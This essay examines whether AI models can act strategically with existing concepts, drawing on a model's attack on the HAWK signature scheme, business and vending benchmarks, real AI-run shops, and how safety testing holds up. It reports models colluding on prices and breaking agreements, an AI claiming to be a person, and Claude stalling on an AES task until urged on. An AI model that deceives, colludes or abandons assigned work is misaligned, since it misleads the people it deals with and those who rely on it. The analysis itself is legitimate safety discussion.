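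Much strategic ability may need little invention, because people have written at length about bargaining, bluffing, lending, lawsuits and computer security. Suppose a company wants a discount from a supplier. Its buyer could read in the supplier's accounts that a large loan falls due in March, check the contract for a clause on early payment, and offer in February to pay at once in return for 8 percent off. Textbooks on finance, contract law and negotiation cover every step, but few buyers know all three subjects or have time to read every supplier's accounts. A company could run 500 copies of a model, one for each of 500 suppliers, and have the offers ready the same afternoon.

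### The objection from agency

Benson-Tilsen answered that models do not yet use existing concepts skillfully. A commenter on his 2025 debate with Demski thought a stronger objection was that models are very bad at agency, or getting things done over many steps.

The commenter's main example was a version of Claude that Anthropic had put in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money, claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The commenter wrote that a high school student would have done better, and suspected that serious research also depends on agency. They would be at least 75 percent confident in short timelines if a model showed competent agency.

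Benson-Tilsen probably disagreed. He would not be very surprised if more reinforcement learning soon let models manage vending machines, and he didn't think a lack of agency ruled out AI killing everyone within five years. He thought even old chess programs like Deep Blue had enough agency to be very scary. The commenter replied that agency at chess is different from agency in the real world, since there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones.

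### The attack on HAWK

The best evidence that a model can use existing concepts skilfully in an adversarial field comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

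HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, which is a way of moving the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as a sheet of squared paper does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could attack a scheme of this kind, but they had not settled whether one was within reach in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of

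2^(64−38) = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

If 2^38 steps take three hours, then 2^64 steps of the same kind would take about 23,000 years. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

A cryptographer wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the attack extends familiar tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. The model still had to discover a fact about this particular lattice, which it did through a long literature review, mathematical reasoning and computer experiments, with several copies working together. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, but a second pursued it and eventually convinced the first. The researcher in charge was not an expert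 in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

This counts strongly against Benson-Tilsen's answer, at least in cryptography. But it tests only part of strategic capacity, because HAWK was a fixed, published design that could not react. The copies needed only one success, and they could fail a hundred times and lose only computing time. They could also easily check whether an attack worked by running it.

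In a second project from the same announcement, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first declined because it thought any improvement was impossible. Later it looked for easy attacks and tried to switch to another cipher. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to keep going and to look for something worth publishing. Three days after the last message, Claude found a technique it named the Möbius Bridge, which led to an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Claude worked almost entirely on its own, and the researcher contributed no cryptography but supplied some of the persistence that the commenter thought models lacked.

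### Running a company for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a simulated software company with $1 million in cash and no customers. Each model ran the company for 500 days, setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients. It had to infer how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from sales records, cancellations and complaints. A simulated competitor responds to product improvements by raising customers' expectations, which offsets 2 to 5 points of a 10-point improvement.

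Each model had three attempts:

| Player | Cash after its best attempt | Attempts ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |

The other 12 models finished below $100,000 or went bankrupt every time. The fixed rules kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. They had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers tried many versions and reported the best one, while a model had to learn about the market as it went along.

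The strong models used standard business techniques, such as estimating how many customers would cancel and forecasting cash under several scenarios. They had to learn on the spot which advertising worked for which customers, and notice when the market changed. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more on the best channels than they would have by choosing at random, and forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models did.

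Much of the difficulty comes from the changing market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting balance. This suggests that the number of steps isn't the only problem, although 50 days may be too short for anyone to recover the initial costs.

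### A formula from 1951

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the commenter's example. A model manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

The researchers compared the models with a program that uses textbook rules for managing stock. One of them, known as the newsvendor rule, dates from at least 1951. It tells a seller to stock enough to meet demand with probability

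lost profit / (lost profit + loss on unsold stock)

If a missed sale costs 3 yuan in profit and an expired snack costs 2, the ratio is 3/(3 + 2), or 3/5, so the seller should stock enough to meet demand 60 percent of the time.

The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three attempts, averaging 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 attempts beat the program. These four had almost certainly read about inventory rules in training, so they failed because they applied known concepts inconsistently, not because they lacked one. Benson-Tilsen's answer would predict this failure, but it no longer fits GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model tested.

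Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the models learned from experience. In 13 of the 15 attempts, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Conditions changed over the period, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the models failed to learn, but some mistakes are hard to explain any other way. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the order, then made the same mistake with the same four machines on day 168, although it had a notebook where it could have recorded the problem.

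### Bargaining with rival models

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, simulated a year of competition between vending machines run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either rival, and won.

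The temptation to break such a deal is a standard topic in economics. Suppose two vending machines sell cans that cost $1 each, and 100 customers pass by each day. If both charge $3, each sells 50 cans and makes $100. If one drops to $2.50 and attracts 90 customers, it makes 90 × $1.50 = $135, while the other makes 10 × $2 = $20. If both charge $2.50, each makes $75. Breaking the deal is therefore profitable as long as the other machine's price stays at $3.

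None of this needed a new concept. During the game, the models had to learn what customers would pay and how far to trust each rival. Their behaviour was strategic, but their opponents were other language models that were probably trained on much the same material. The game doesn't show how Opus 5 would do against an experienced human trader, or against people who could stop dealing with a known cheat.

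The size of the victory is uncertain too. Both reports give Opus 5 a result of $11,182, which is exactly its average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs a business on its own. The reports may therefore have used the solo score for the competition by mistake. The solo test also includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra leads the solo test with an average balance of $15,515 after a simulated year.

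### Real shops

The results are much worse with real customers. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported in November that the café usually made fewer than ten sales a day. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs then had current models start businesses from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five on 30 November with $1,000 apiece. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but no human help. They could not send unsolicited offers, and each business had to sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* includes a business that offered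 same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

These cases can't show that a person would have done better, because few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours and a café can fail because of its location. They do show that high scores in simulations haven't yet led to reliable profits. There is still some reason to accept the agency objection, although the vending machine is no longer a good example of it.

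### Where slow learning should hurt

A model that is slow to learn during use should have the most trouble with opponents who change tactics. Suppose a rival adopts a new tactic every T days, and the model needs L days to understand and counter it. The share of the time in which the model has a suitable plan is

1 − L/T

With T = 30, a model that needs 3 days has a suitable plan 90 percent of the time, and a model that needs 20 days has one only a third of the time. A model that needs more than 30 days is always responding to the previous tactic. A long test in a static market would not reveal this weakness. *MerchantBench* (2026), another simulated business test, makes the same criticism of long tests in which products and demand stay the same.

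Organisations with unwritten rules are another difficult case. A company's policy may say that the finance director approves large purchases, when in practice nobody buys anything that one senior engineer dislikes. A new employee works this out after seeing two or three requests fail. A model could too, if it connects the failures, but it has to remember the lesson for the next request. A model can also lose track of written rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI managing a San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's policy but forgotten it, and had to be reminded.

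Models should have the most difficulty in situations that no text describes. A model running one of the first insurance companies, before anyone had the concept of moral hazard, might see claims rise after customers bought cover. It might conclude from its existing concepts that thieves had become more active and raise prices, but claims would keep rising. The remedy is to make customers pay the first part of any loss, but only someone who suspected that insurance was changing customers' behaviour would think of it. Running a thousand copies of the model might not help, because they could all make the same mistake.

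### What notes, retraining and people can add

Notes help when the model can put the lesson into words. In *CEO-Bench*, the software erased each model's history every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a memory file the model had written. Fable 5 still revised its strategy late in the simulation. But GLM-5.3-Flash's repeated mistake shows that a memory file is not enough, because the model has to recognize a lesson, write it down and look it up at the right moment.

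Retraining can teach every copy of the model a lesson without any note. But it is slower, and a model tends to learn little from a single document, so retraining suits a tactic that rivals will use for years better than one they will drop next month. Human partners can often help faster. An employee can explain the engineer's veto in one sentence, and in the AES work, a researcher with no special knowledge of cryptography kept the model working on a hard problem. Together these aids should remove much of the loss in ordinary organisations, where somebody already understands the situation, but they help least when the situation is new to everyone.

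### Whether weak concept learning makes a model safer

HAWK is strong evidence that a model could be dangerous without forming new concepts. Its expert reviewers missed a weakness that a model found with mostly familiar tools. If the same had happened to a scheme already in use, the attack's lack of originality would not have protected the people relying on it. Safety tests should therefore measure what a model can do with the concepts it already has, including when it can use notes, tools and many copies of itself.

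The poor results in real shops offer only limited reassurance, because a model that is hopeless at running a café might still be dangerous in security work. A shop has to satisfy customers every day, but an attack on a fixed target can fail repeatedly before it succeeds.

Weak concept learning may have a different benefit for safety, which is that it makes test results last longer. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 1,000 varied test situations. If its true failure rate in such situations were 0.3 percent, the chance of passing every test would be

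(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent. This conclusion still applies to every copy of the model six months later, as long as the weights stay fixed and the situations are like those in the test. If the model keeps learning, the testers would need to examine the copies again, because each may gain different concepts from its own work. A participant in another online discussion expected developers to avoid this kind of learning, partly because it would threaten their control over the weights.

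This benefit is easy to lose. A model with fixed weights and a growing file of notes may behave differently in June than it did in March. People can at least read the notes and test the model with them in its context. Retraining the model on each month's experience would lose more of the benefit, because people can't easily read a change in the weights. Developers who want models to cope with changing opponents and unfamiliar situations will have good commercial reasons to retrain them anyway.

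Fixed concepts can also cause failures that tests don't reveal. The imaginary insurer might pass every test written before insurance changed its customers' behaviour. It would then confidently apply the wrong concept, and the testers would not have known to check for this because they also lacked the right one.
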